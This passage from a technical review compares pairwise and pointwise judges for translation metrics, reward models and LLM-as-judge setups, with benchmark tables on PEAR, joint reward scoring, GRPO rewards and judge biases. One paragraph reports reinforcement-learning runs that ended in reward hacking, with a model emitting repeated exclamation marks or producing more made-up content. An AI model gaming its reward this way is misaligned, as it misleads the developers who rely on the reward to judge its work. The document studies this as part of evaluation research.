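| 3.5 billion | Human | 69.0 | 69.8 | 0.8 |
| 3.5 billion | Human and synthetic | 69.4 | 70.1 | 0.7 |

The gain is small. In the first row, it corresponds to judging 57.9% of translation pairs correctly instead of 57.2%. But the gain appears in all four rows, and PEAR ranks higher each time in the developers' significance test. The smallest PEAR, trained only on human labels, also matches a metric that scores translations one at a time, has six times as many parameters, and was trained with the synthetic labels.

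COMETKiwi, a pointwise metric of the same size, has an average agreement of 64.0 on this test, 5.4 points below PEAR. The matched baseline scores 4.6 points above COMETKiwi without comparing candidates, so measuring PEAR only against COMETKiwi would have made the gain from comparison look much larger.

Even this match leaves one question open, because PEAR differs from its baseline in both what it reads and what it learns from.

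| | Reads one translation | Reads two together |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from scores | The matched baseline | |
| Learns from differences | ReMedy | PEAR |

Tan and Monz's results suggest that learning from comparisons may help even when the model reads one translation at a time, so some of PEAR's 0.8 points could come from its training target. Testing this would require training the same network to score each translation separately and learn from the difference between the two scores.

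The gain also depends on training details. Without the swap penalty, PEAR's average agreement was 68.9, only 0.3 above the baseline. With squared error instead of the Huber loss, the average was 69.1.

Larger metrics that score one translation at a time are still competitive. Among metrics that use no reference, MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE-XXL, with 13 billion parameters, reached 71.4, and the best PEAR reached 70.5 after further training on 2023 data. MetricX was better at ranking whole systems (84.9 against 82.7), but PEAR was slightly better on pairs of translations (58.3 against 58.0). ReMedy with 9 billion parameters, which also uses a reference, reached 73.3 on WMT 2024 MQM data. As in the 2025 competition, a larger network or a reference can matter more than comparing with another translation.

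PEAR also disagrees with other good metrics unusually often. Its developers found that its predicted differences correlated with those of the same MetricX model at about 0.71 for English–German, 0.51 for English–Spanish and 0.26 for Japanese–Chinese. PEAR may detect errors that other metrics miss, or its scores may depend on something that doesn't matter to raters.

### Graded differences against a binary choice

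To compare PEAR with MT-Ranker, the developers had to remove every pair with tied human scores, which left 108,488 pairs. PEAR chose the better translation in 68.0% of them on average, and MT-Ranker, a model ten times its size, did so in 65.8%. PEAR did better for English–German (69.2% against 64.7%) and English–Spanish (67.5% against 65.0%) but slightly worse for Japanese–Chinese (67.2% against 67.8%).

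This is weak evidence that predicting differences is better than choosing a winner, because PEAR learned from millions of differences between human scores, while MT-Ranker's standard training uses no human scores. When Moosa and colleagues gave MT-Ranker further training on human judgements, it improved on every benchmark they tried. A fair test would train the same network separately on the same human data, once to predict the differences and once to predict only their signs.

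### Consistency among three candidates

Sign reversal is a requirement for two candidates, and there is a similar one for three. If A is 5 points better than B, and B is 4 points worse than C, then A should be 1 point better than C:

Δ_AC = Δ_AB + Δ_BC = 5 + (−4) = 1

PEAR only roughly satisfies this. Over all triples of systems, the two sides differed by 18.9% of the size of a typical difference. Without the swap penalty, the gap was 56.1%, so training for one kind of consistency also improved the other.

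A judge that satisfied both rules exactly would be equivalent to one that scores each candidate alone. If c is any fixed translation of the source and g(a) = Δₐ꜀, the two rules give Δₐᵦ = Δₐ꜀ + Δ꜀ᵦ = g(a) − g(b), the difference between two separate scores. So if a consistent joint judge does better than a pointwise one, the reason must be that a limited network can compute the scores more easily when it also sees another candidate, since pointwise scores could express the same comparisons.

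Judges that only return preferences can be more obviously inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, asked language models to compare every pair among four answers. GPT-5.2 produced at least one such cycle in 5.0% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 8.2%. The researchers counted ties as no preference and attributed the cycles mainly to random errors.

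Their remedy is to find the overall order that contradicts the fewest judgements, drop the judgements that contradict it, and score each answer by its remaining wins minus losses. Suppose a fourth answer, D, loses to all three answers in the cycle above. A, B and C each start with two wins and one loss, so they tie. If the program drops the preference for C over A, then A scores 2, B scores 1, C scores 0 and D scores −3.

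With a single cycle like this, nothing shows which of the three judgements was wrong, so the program has turned a tie into an arbitrary order. Larger sets of answers provide more evidence, because a wrong judgement tends to be part of more cycles than a correct one. Liu and colleagues used the cleaned scores to train a model with 14 billion parameters, which scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The same model scored 52.0 when its training rewards were Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.1.

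### Scoring several answers in one pass

A model that gives each of several answers a number cannot produce cycles among them, and it needs only one pass through the network. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built such a reward model for questions about images and videos. It joins the question and all N answers into one sequence, with a special marker between the answers. At the last word of each answer, a small network turns the main network's internal state into a score. The training loss is the cross-entropy

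L = −log( exp(r_best) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ) )

where r_best is the score of the answer that raters liked most. If four answers score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first has a share of 0.64 in the sum. The loss is 0.44 if raters also liked that answer most, and 1.44 if they liked the second. With two answers, the formula is identical to the Bradley–Terry loss.

The loss does not depend on the order of the other answers, and adding 10 to every score would not change it. So answers to two different questions can both score 2 without being equally good. The model gives each answer its own score, but in practice these scores are relative.

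Yang and colleagues compared it with a version that scores each answer in a separate pass and trains with the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained both versions on 73,000 examples and tested them on six benchmarks, using two base models, Molmo2-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model scored the raters' preferred answer highest.

| Benchmark | Answers | Molmo2, joint | Molmo2, single | Qwen3-VL, joint | Qwen3-VL, single |
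|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 2 | 62.1 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 2 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 2 | 88.8 | 64.7 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| VideoRewardBench | 2 | 64.3 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
| MR²Bench-Image | 4 | 52.5 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| MR²Bench-Video | 4 | 47.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
| **Average** | | **64.8** | **54.0** | **65.1** | **63.0** |

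With Molmo2, joint scoring did better than single scoring by almost 11 points. With Qwen3-VL, the average gain was 2.1 points, and single scoring did better on three of the six benchmarks, all of which have two candidate answers. On the two benchmarks with four answers, joint scoring did better with both base models, by between 7 and 11 points.

The large gain with Molmo2 partly reflects a poor baseline. When Yang and colleagues prompted the original Molmo2-4B to compare answers in pairs, without any reward training, it averaged 59.7, while the single-answer reward model trained from it averaged 54.0. The prompted Qwen3-VL averaged 63.5, only 1.6 points below the version trained to score answers jointly.

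The loss also changed along with the input, which makes it harder to credit the gain to comparison. The joint version used cross-entropy over all the answers, and the separate version used Bradley–Terry on pairs. A cleaner test would apply cross-entropy to scores from separate passes. The choice of loss matters somewhat, since the average fell from 64.8 to 63.8 when Yang and colleagues kept joint scoring but trained on the full ranking.

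The other complication is that the network reads from left to right, so it can compare each answer only with the ones before it. It scores the first answer without any comparison and the fourth after reading three others. The team shuffled the answers in training, which stops the model from learning to favour a position. An answer's score can still depend on its position, and a later answer that exposes an error in the first cannot change the first answer's score. PEAR's encoder doesn't have this limit, because it reads in both directions.

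Joint scoring saves time more clearly than it improves accuracy. With four answers about a video, it was up to 3.9 times as fast as separate scoring, because the network processes the video only once. For images it was about twice as fast, since the answers make up a larger share of the input.

### Returning only an order

Niu and colleagues' Ranking Reward Model reads four answers and returns their order without any scores. It learns to pick the right order from the 24 possible ones. Like MT-Ranker, it cannot indicate a tie or the size of a gap. It also can't rank eight answers directly, so the program ranks two groups of four and then merges them.

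The Ranking Reward Model is trained on rankings that always place correct answers above incorrect ones. Within each group, the order usually comes from the scores of an ordinary reward model that reads one answer at a time. If that model scored an incorrect answer above a correct one, a stronger language model decides the order instead. The Ranking Reward Model therefore learns largely to reproduce a pointwise model's rankings, after the team has filtered out the clearest mistakes.

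### What happens when the judge supplies the training reward

Both teams used their models in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. For each prompt, the model in training writes several answers, and the judge gives each a reward s. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage, (s − mean)/standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

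GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so it compares the answers even if the judge doesn't, and adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Here too, joint judging helps only if it adds something beyond this subtraction. Niu and colleagues argue that ordinary rewards still cause two problems.

When a program marks answers only as right or wrong, all the answers to a prompt may get the same mark. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from those answers. In the reported runs, the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% late in training.

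The other problem is that an ordinary reward model's scores are unbounded, so one extreme score can distort the whole group. Suppose four answers get scores of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 10. The table compares the advantages computed from these scores with those computed from evenly spaced ranks.

| Reward | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from the score | −0.63 | −0.58 | −0.52 | 1.73 |
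| Advantage from the rank | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

Training on scores discourages the second-best answer almost as much as the worst, while training on ranks encourages it. Ranks are the better reward if the score of 10 was a glitch, but they discard useful information if the last answer really was far better than the rest.

Niu and colleagues tested this on writing tasks by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters. It initially scored 70.06 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that another model grades. They used two existing reward models, first with their original scores and then with those scores converted to ranks.

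| Source of the reward | WritingBench, scores | WritingBench, ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| Ranking Reward Model | | 81.33 |

Converting the scores to ranks added 0.8 and 1.6 points. The Ranking Reward Model added another 6.6, but the team had trained it on rankings built for this purpose, while the other two were general reward models. The team did not compare the Ranking Reward Model with a pointwise reward model trained on the same rankings.

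For mathematics, the team added a rank bonus of at most 0.1 to the usual mark for a correct answer. A model with 8 billion parameters trained this way averaged 65.9% over eight mathematics benchmarks, against 62.9% with ordinary GRPO and 64.2% with DAPO, a variant that skips prompts whose answers all got the same mark. The ranking was not the only change, because the new method also favoured shorter answers and limited the penalty for a correct answer that ranked low.

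When Niu and colleagues replaced the Ranking Reward Model's order with a random one that still placed correct answers above incorrect ones, they kept about 70% of the improvement over ordinary GRPO. On four benchmarks, ordinary GRPO averaged 36.3%, the random order 37.5% and the Ranking Reward Model 38.0%. It is not obvious why a random order should help, because the ordinary reward already puts correct answers above wrong ones. The gain also depended on the number of answers per prompt. Over eight benchmarks, the Ranking Reward Model averaged 55.3% and ordinary GRPO 54.3% with eight answers per prompt, but both averaged 55.4% with sixteen.

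Yang and colleagues used their joint reward model to train Molmo2-4B for 500 steps, with four answers per prompt, and compared the result with that of training with the single-answer reward model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Joint reward | Single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision, win rate | 54.6 | 60.2 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 92.4 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| MMHal, 0 to 6 | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.17 |

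Training with the joint reward gave better results than training with the single reward on all three benchmarks of open-ended answers, and it roughly preserved the model's scores on 24 standard ones. Two of the four runs with the single reward ended in reward hacking, where a model learns to earn high rewards with bad answers. In one, the model answered everything with repeated exclamation marks, and in the other, its rate of made-up content rose from 39.6% to 52.1%.

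Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to comparison, but the runs also had different settings. The joint run updated all of the language model's weights at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, with a penalty of 0.05 for drifting from the starting model. None of the four single-reward runs used that combination. The best of them, shown in the table, trained only a small set of added weights at half the learning rate, with a penalty of 0.02. That run could have gained less because it changed the model less.

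## Language models as judges of competing answers

A developer with no human judgements to train on can still build a judge by writing a prompt that contains the question, one or more answers and instructions for judging them. A general-purpose language model then replies with a score or a verdict. The developer can switch from scoring to comparing just by changing the prompt. But unlike COMET-poly and PEAR, the model has not learned from raters' scores how much a difference between two answers should count.

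### Scoring one answer alone

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked twelve language models to rate single answers without a reference. They used 5,000 prompts from a public collection that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Each model rated every answer ten times, on a scale of 1 to 5 and again on a scale of 1 to 10. They set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to 0.7.

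The same model often gave the same answer different ratings. For the most consistent models, 70–80% of ratings matched the model's most frequent rating for that answer, compared with 40–50% for the least consistent. Ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. On the 1–10 scale, preferred answers often averaged above 8, and some of the largest judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

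Scores that cluster on a few values produce ties. The table shows how often three of the models scored the preferred answer higher than, the same as or lower than the rejected one. The last column excludes tied pairs.

| Judge | Scale | Higher | Tied | Lower | Right when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 87% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 84% |
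| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% | 70% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 55% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 52% |

The wider scale halved InternLM's ties, but the newly decided pairs were split almost evenly between right and wrong orders, so the change did not help. For Llama, nearly three quarters of the newly decided pairs were in the right order. The preferences came from GPT-4, so "right" here means agreeing with another model.

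Averaging a judge's scores over many runs removes the variation between runs but leaves the scores crowded together. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, score pairs of answers to 29 questions, fifty times per answer. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, more than the usual gap between the two answers.

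A judge may also lack the right answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four open-weight models rate known right and wrong answers from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the prompt included the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap more than doubled. A rival answer could supply some of the same information, but it may be wrong.

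### Asking which of two answers is better

The simplest way to add contrast is to show the judge two answers, labelled A and B, and ask which is better. The prompt often allows a tie. The judge no longer has to decide whether a good answer deserves an 8 or a 9, so the crowding of scores doesn't matter.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested Google's Gemini models as judges on questions about Romanian government documents. A Gemini model wrote 100 questions and, for each, a sound text and a deliberately flawed one. Two native speakers picked the better text in each pair. Gemini models then either scored the two texts separately from 0 to 10 or read them together and chose one. The criteria were faithfulness (the answer sticks to the source document), answer relevance (the answer addresses the question) and context relevance (the retrieved passage contains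 little unneeded material).

The table shows the percentage agreement with the human choices, first for separate scores and then for direct comparison. It also includes results of the same test on an English dataset.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian, faithfulness | 86 / 85 | 82 / 81 | 76 / 76 |
| Romanian, answer relevance | 83 / 90 | 83 / 80 | 76 / 77 |
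| Romanian, context relevance | 70 / 65 | 0 / 8 | 2 / 5 |
| English, faithfulness | 85 / 88 | 90 / 92 | 86 / 85 |
| English, answer relevance | 69 / 73 | 89 / 92 | 70 / 82 |
| English, context relevance | 85 / 78 | 90 / 90 | 20 / 32 |

Creanga and Dinu recommend comparison for answer relevance, mainly because Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human choices in 90% of cases with comparison and 83% without it. That is a difference of seven pairs out of 100, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse with comparison. Over the nine Romanian results, comparison did better in four, worse in four and the same in one. In English it did better in six and worse in two. The figures near zero are strange, because random choice between two texts would give 50%. In those cases the judge must usually have chosen the passage with an irrelevant page added, so it probably applied a different criterion.

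*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared two ways of using language models to judge counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge a hateful message without removing it. Twelve open-weight models judged replies on four qualities, under three styles of prompt. Each model chose the better reply in each pair and also scored every reply separately, and the researchers turned the separate scores into preferences. The two methods did not differ significantly in their agreement with experts, either for replies to the same message (p = 0.073) or for replies to different messages (p = 0.188).

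Four models gave the lowest score to every reply in 47 of their 48 test conditions, so converting those scores into comparisons produced only ties. Models that used more of the scale could do better with separate scores than with direct comparison. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged the coherence of replies, its kappa was 0.353 from separate scores and 0.245 from direct comparison, a significant difference.

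The experts' preferences may have biased the test. Five experts scored the replies individually, and the researchers derived the preferred reply in each pair from those scores. About half of the pairs tied. The experts might have broken some of these ties if they had compared the replies directly.

Comparison made the models agree with one another. When judging pairs of replies to the same message, OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.390 with the other models but only 0.107 with the experts. A panel of model judges could therefore reach a clear majority and still disagree with the experts.

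### Showing extra answers as context

A judge that already sees two answers can also read others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd Comparative Reasoning*, developed a method in which the extra answers never compete for the verdict. They serve only to bring out details in A and B:

1. Several language models of different sizes write extra answers to the question.
2. The judge compares A with each extra answer, then B with each extra answer, and writes out its reasoning. With n extra answers, this gives 2n written comparisons.
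3. The program keeps the comparisons that A or B lost, because they tend to contain detailed criticism. When an answer wins, the judge often just calls it correct.
4. A language model rewrites these comparisons to remove the verdicts.
5. The judge reads A, B and the remaining comparisons, and picks the better answer.

In one example, the task was to label a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Answer A gave the right label and explained it by quoting words that were not in the tweet. Answer B gave only the label. A judge given only these two answers chose A for its explanation. When the judge also compared A with an extra answer, it detected the made-up quotations and chose B in its final verdict.

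The researchers tested the method on five benchmarks of answer pairs with known preferences. The table shows accuracy in percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. In every row, the judge sees A and B together.

| Method | RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | EvalBias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 85.2 | 66.1 | 82.1 | 66.3 | 68.5 | 73.6 |
| 16 criteria in the prompt | 87.3 | 69.1 | 82.8 | 66.6 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
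| Majority of 16 verdicts | 87.9 | 68.9 | 82.4 | 68.6 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| 16 random comparisons with extra answers | 91.2 | 69.5 | 83.1 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 78.6 |
| 16 critical comparisons, verdicts removed | 91.8 | 70.6 | 83.6 | 70.4 | 85.0 | 80.3 |

The full method gained 6.7 points over a single verdict, but it used far more computation. It gained 3.6 points over a fairer baseline, the majority vote of 16 verdicts. Much of that gain comes from EvalBias, a benchmark built around known biases of judges. On the other four benchmarks, the method gained an average of about 2 points over the majority vote. Four other judges also gained 3.5 to 8.7 points over a single verdict, although two of them got slightly worse on HelpSteer2.

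The criticism seems to matter more than the extra answers. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the comparisons that A or B had won, average accuracy was 76.5%, about the same as voting. They did not ask the judge to criticise A and B one at a time and then reread its criticisms, so some of the gain might be possible without extra answers.

The method takes a lot of computation. Sixteen comparisons require at least eight extra answers, sixteen judgements and sixteen rewrites before the final verdict, and discarding the comparisons that A or B won requires more. To reduce this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 30,000 judgements that GPT-4o had produced this way. It averaged 63.0%, against 61.1% for the same model trained on ordinary judgements. But an instruction-following version of Qwen 2.5 7B had reached 66.1% with just a prompt.

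Züfle and colleagues got a different result when they tested a 70-billion-parameter language model on the same data as COMET-poly. They prompted it with GEMBA, which asks a language model to score a translation, and added other translations to the prompt.

| What the prompt contains besides the source and translation | Pearson | Tau-b | MAE | Seconds per 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.266 | 0.199 | 27.6 | 196 |
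| The most similar other translation | 0.245 | 0.185 | 28.2 | 254 |
| The same, scoring both jointly | 0.235 | 0.149 | 28.6 | 146 |
| The same, with its human score | 0.276 | 0.187 | 27.4 | 256 |
| A scored translation of a similar source | 0.195 | 0.099 | 28.3 | 233 |

Only the other translation's human score helped, and even then tau-b was lower than with no context. When the prompt also contained a reference, the score helped on all three measures. Random translations did about as well as similar ones, and adding more translations gave no consistent gain.

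The large drop in tau-b under joint scoring may partly come from pooling translations of different source texts. A judge that scores two translations further apart to show which is better could rank them well but make its scores less comparable across source texts.

GEMBA received one other translation as context and returned a number, while in crowd comparison, Zhang and colleagues' judge wrote out many comparisons before deciding.

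### Deriving criteria from a comparison

Comparing every pair becomes expensive when there are many candidates. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, therefore use comparison only to decide what to look for, and then score each answer separately:

1. Several language models each answer the question.
2. The judge compares these answers, turns their differences into a list of criteria, and gives each criterion a weight. The weights add up to 100.
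3. The judge scores a baseline answer using the weighted criteria.
4. The judge scores every other answer using the same criteria, with the baseline answer and its evaluation in the prompt.

Comparing translations A, B and C of the permit sentence would bring up the price and the meaning of "vale". A general instruction to check accuracy doesn't mention either.

The judge scores each candidate by comparing it with a fixed baseline answer, or anchor. Because the anchor and the criteria are the same for every candidate, a candidate's score doesn't depend on which other systems are in the evaluation.

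The table shows how accuracy changed as Wang and colleagues added each part, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Score each answer alone | 56.9% |
| Criteria written without seeing any answers | 61.3% |
| Criteria from several answers by one model | 59.7% |
| Criteria from answers by different models | 64.7% |
| The same, with a baseline answer | 69.6% |

About a third of the total gain comes from having the judge write criteria from the question, without comparing answers. Criteria based on comparing several answers by one model were worse, perhaps because such answers share the same omissions and errors. Answers by different models added 3.3 points, and the baseline answer added another 5.0. With three other judges, the full method gained between 11 and 15 points over scoring alone, but Wang and colleagues do not report the intermediate steps for those judges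 here.

SCAN evaluates 21 models on 3,343 questions. Comparing every pair of models would take 210 judgements per question, or about 702,000 in total. Scoring every answer takes about 70,000 judgements, plus the calls needed to write the extra answers and derive the criteria.

### The results side by side

Each row of the table compares a judge with less contrast to one with more. The rows use different measures, so only the direction of each difference can be compared between them.

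| Test | Less contrast | More contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd comparison, GPT-4o, against 16 votes on A and B | 76.7% | 80.3% |
| SCAN, DeepSeek-R1, criteria without and with different models' answers | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| GEMBA, without and with another translation | tau-b 0.199 | tau-b 0.185 |
| Romanian answer relevance, Gemini 2.5 Pro, separate scores against comparison | 83% | 90% |
| Romanian answer relevance, Gemini 3 Pro, the same | 83% | 80% |
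| Counterspeech coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B, the same | kappa 0.353 | kappa 0.245 |

In the two tests with steady gains, the judge wrote how the answers differed before it gave a verdict or score. The counterspeech judges could return only a label or a number. This difference might explain the pattern, but the tests also differ in task, model and measure, and nobody has varied the written reasoning while keeping the rest fixed.

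### Order and position

A judge may favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Yagubyan's judges compared each pair of answers fifty times, in random order. GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to answer A on 21 of the 29 questions, which would be unlikely if it had no bias (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is consistent with chance. Yagubyan attributes GPT-4o-mini's preference to position, but that model also wrote every answer A, so it may have favoured its own style.

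When a model ranks three answers, the position of the third can also affect how it orders the other two. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked Llama 3 models to rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C and checked whether the order of A and B had changed. The 70-billion-parameter model reversed the order in 7.1% of cases when C came last in the prompt and in 13.5% when it came first. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 10.5% and 17.0%.

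This is pool dependence in a prompted judge, but its size is uncertain. Yagubyan's judges departed from their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time when only the order in the prompt changed. Tripathi and colleagues would need to show a judge the same three answers twice to learn how many of their reversals were ordinary variation.

### Attractive features that should not count

Comparing answers draws a judge's attention to their differences, including irrelevant ones. Tripathi and colleagues measured this with 80 questions from MT-Bench and answers from six older models. After the judge compared two answers, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, complex or flattering, with instructions not to change any facts. The judge then compared the pair again, and the verdict flipped if the rewritten answer won. The researchers repeated the test with the judge scoring each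 answer separately from 1 to 7.

They also tested ties, using 400 questions with formatting rules that a program could check. Both answers to each question followed all the rules, so a judge of formatting should have called every pair a tie.

| Judge | Flipped, separate scores | Flipped, comparison | Tied, separate scores | Tied, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
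| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

About 35% of the verdicts flipped when the models compared answers, and 9% flipped when they scored each answer separately. The rate was nearly the same for all three kinds of rewriting, and the larger models were no more resistant than the small ones.

Some flips may be justified, because some of the original answers came from weak models such as Alpaca-13B, and a rewrite by a much stronger model may have made them clearer. MT-Bench has no checkable criterion, so the test measures changes from the judge's first verdict, not errors.

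Separate scores may also flip less often because they are coarse. A judge that gives most answers the same score will rarely reverse their order. The formatting questions provide a check on this. The researchers paired an answer that followed every rule with one that broke one, two or three of them. When neither answer was rewritten, both methods generally identified the better one, especially when the other broke several rules. When the worse answer was made more assertive, comparison became much less accurate for answers that broke one or two rules, while the accuracy of separate scoring hardly changed. So separate scores resisted the distraction even where they could tell good answers from bad.

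### Winners between nearly equal answers

Yagubyan's judges usually picked a winner even when their own separate scores for the two answers were close. The gap averaged 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. For about a quarter of the questions, more than 20% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict, and the highest rate was 56%.

Yagubyan concludes that comparison exaggerates differences that hardly exist. That seems right for the unstable questions, but on many others the verdicts were very steady. On the median question, the minority verdict came up 4% or 6% of the time, depending on the judge, and about a third of the questions got the same verdict every time. A judge that picks the same answer fifty times is responding to some difference, though perhaps an irrelevant one.

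The scores also clustered near 9, which left little room for real differences to show. With fifty scores per answer and a standard deviation of 0.6, the gap between two averages has a standard error of about 0.12, so gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 are small but probably not all noise. The study did not collect human preferences on the same 29 questions, which would have shown whether the steady winners were really better.

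### What the audit of peer context measured

Guerra and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a judge rates one answer while seeing what others have said about the question. Open-weight models answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, then answered again after reading statements from six simulated people. The six people all supported the right answer, all supported the same wrong answer, or split evenly.

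On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the statements raised the average estimated probability that an answer supported the wrong claim from 14.2% to 32.6% when all six people were wrong. To measure the effect on the judge separately, Guerra and colleagues kept the final answer fixed and had judges rate it from 1 to 5, once with the statements in view and once without.

The coefficient γ summarises each judge's reaction to the statements. It is positive if the statements raise the judge's ratings when the six people are right and lower them when the people are wrong, and negative if the effect is reversed. On TruthfulQA, γ was 0.637 for Mistral-7B, close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B, and negative for the other four judges. Removing each judge's ratings of answers from its own model family did not change the sign of any coefficient.

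These results show that six opinions in the prompt can change the rating of an identical answer, and that the direction of the change depends on the judge. They don't show whether the new ratings are worse. A judge that learns the right answer from the six people should lower its rating of a wrong answer, which would push γ below zero. A contrast effect, in which an answer looks better beside obvious errors, would also push γ below zero. The six people made short claims, not complete rival answers, and the judge never had to rank anything, so the size of the effect may be different when a judge compares candidates.

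### Remedies and their costs

The usual remedy for position bias is to average the results from both orders, as PEAR does, which doubles the number of runs. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.45 when B comes first. The average is 0.575, so A wins, although a single run with B first would have chosen B. Covering every order of four answers would take 24 runs. Averaging removes only the effect of position. Tripathi and colleagues found that 35% of verdicts flipped even after they combined both orders.

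Repeating the comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of fifty runs 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raised this to about 90%, and of eleven runs to 95%, but on the less stable half of the questions even fifty runs were not enough to reach 95%. Setting the temperature to zero requires no extra runs and reduced the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Neither method corrects a judge that is consistently wrong. Rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

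Allowing ties also takes no extra computation, but the option helps little if the judge rarely uses it. In Tripathi and colleagues' study, judges could declare a tie but did so for at most 7.3% of equally good answers. A developer can instead infer a tie, for example when the verdict changes with the order of the answers or when the answers' separate scores are almost the same.

Graded scores retain the size of a difference, and in Tripathi and colleagues' tests they were much harder to distract. Their weakness is crowding. Girrbach and colleagues reduce it by using the probability the model assigns to each possible score n, instead of only the score it writes:

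S = Σ n × p(n)

Weighting each possible score by the probability the judge gives it can separate answers that would otherwise tie. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.1, an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.3, while for another answer the probabilities of 7 and 9 are swapped. The written scores would probably tie, but the weighted scores are 8.2 and 7.8. This method takes one run per answer and gives the same result every time. It raised average accuracy on preference benchmarks by up to 5 points over written scores with ties broken at random. But it needs access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide, and it failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained as a judge.

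Naming the criteria requires only a longer prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, sixteen criteria raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 73.6% to 75.9%, nearly as much as sixteen votes did. Making the judge check each part of an answer can help more. To measure faithfulness, Creanga and Dinu also had the judge split an answer into statements and count how many the source document supports. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human choices in 96% of the Romanian cases, compared with 86% when it gave a single score and 85% when it compared answers.

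Stating the criteria alone is less reliable. Tripathi and colleagues told the judge to check every formatting rule one by one and to ignore length and position, but assertive wording still changed its verdicts. They read the verdict directly from the model's probabilities for A, B and a tie, without having it write out the checks first. Alali and colleagues broke each quality of a reply into a series of questions, also without letting the model write out its reasoning. This did not improve agreement with experts, and many models then gave every reply the same score.

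## Choosing the best of several candidates

Generating extra answers takes little compute, so a developer can have a system write N candidates for an input and keep the one that a judge scores highest. This method is called reranking, or best-of-N sampling. The judge only has to determine which candidate is best, not how good it is.

Only within-input agreement therefore matters when choosing among candidates. For example, the source-only judge has a high global correlation but would have to pick at random, so its picks would average 66.7 on the permit sentence and 10 on the dialect line. The ordering judge, whose global correlation was negative, would pick the best translation both times, for scores of 95 and 15.

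### How much a judge can gain

Suppose the true quality O of each candidate varies around the average for its input following a normal distribution, and measure both O and the judge's score S in standard deviations from that average. If r is the within-input correlation between them, the judge's score can be written as

S = r·O + √(1 − r²)·Z

where Z is random noise, also standard normal. The expected gain from reranking follows in three steps:

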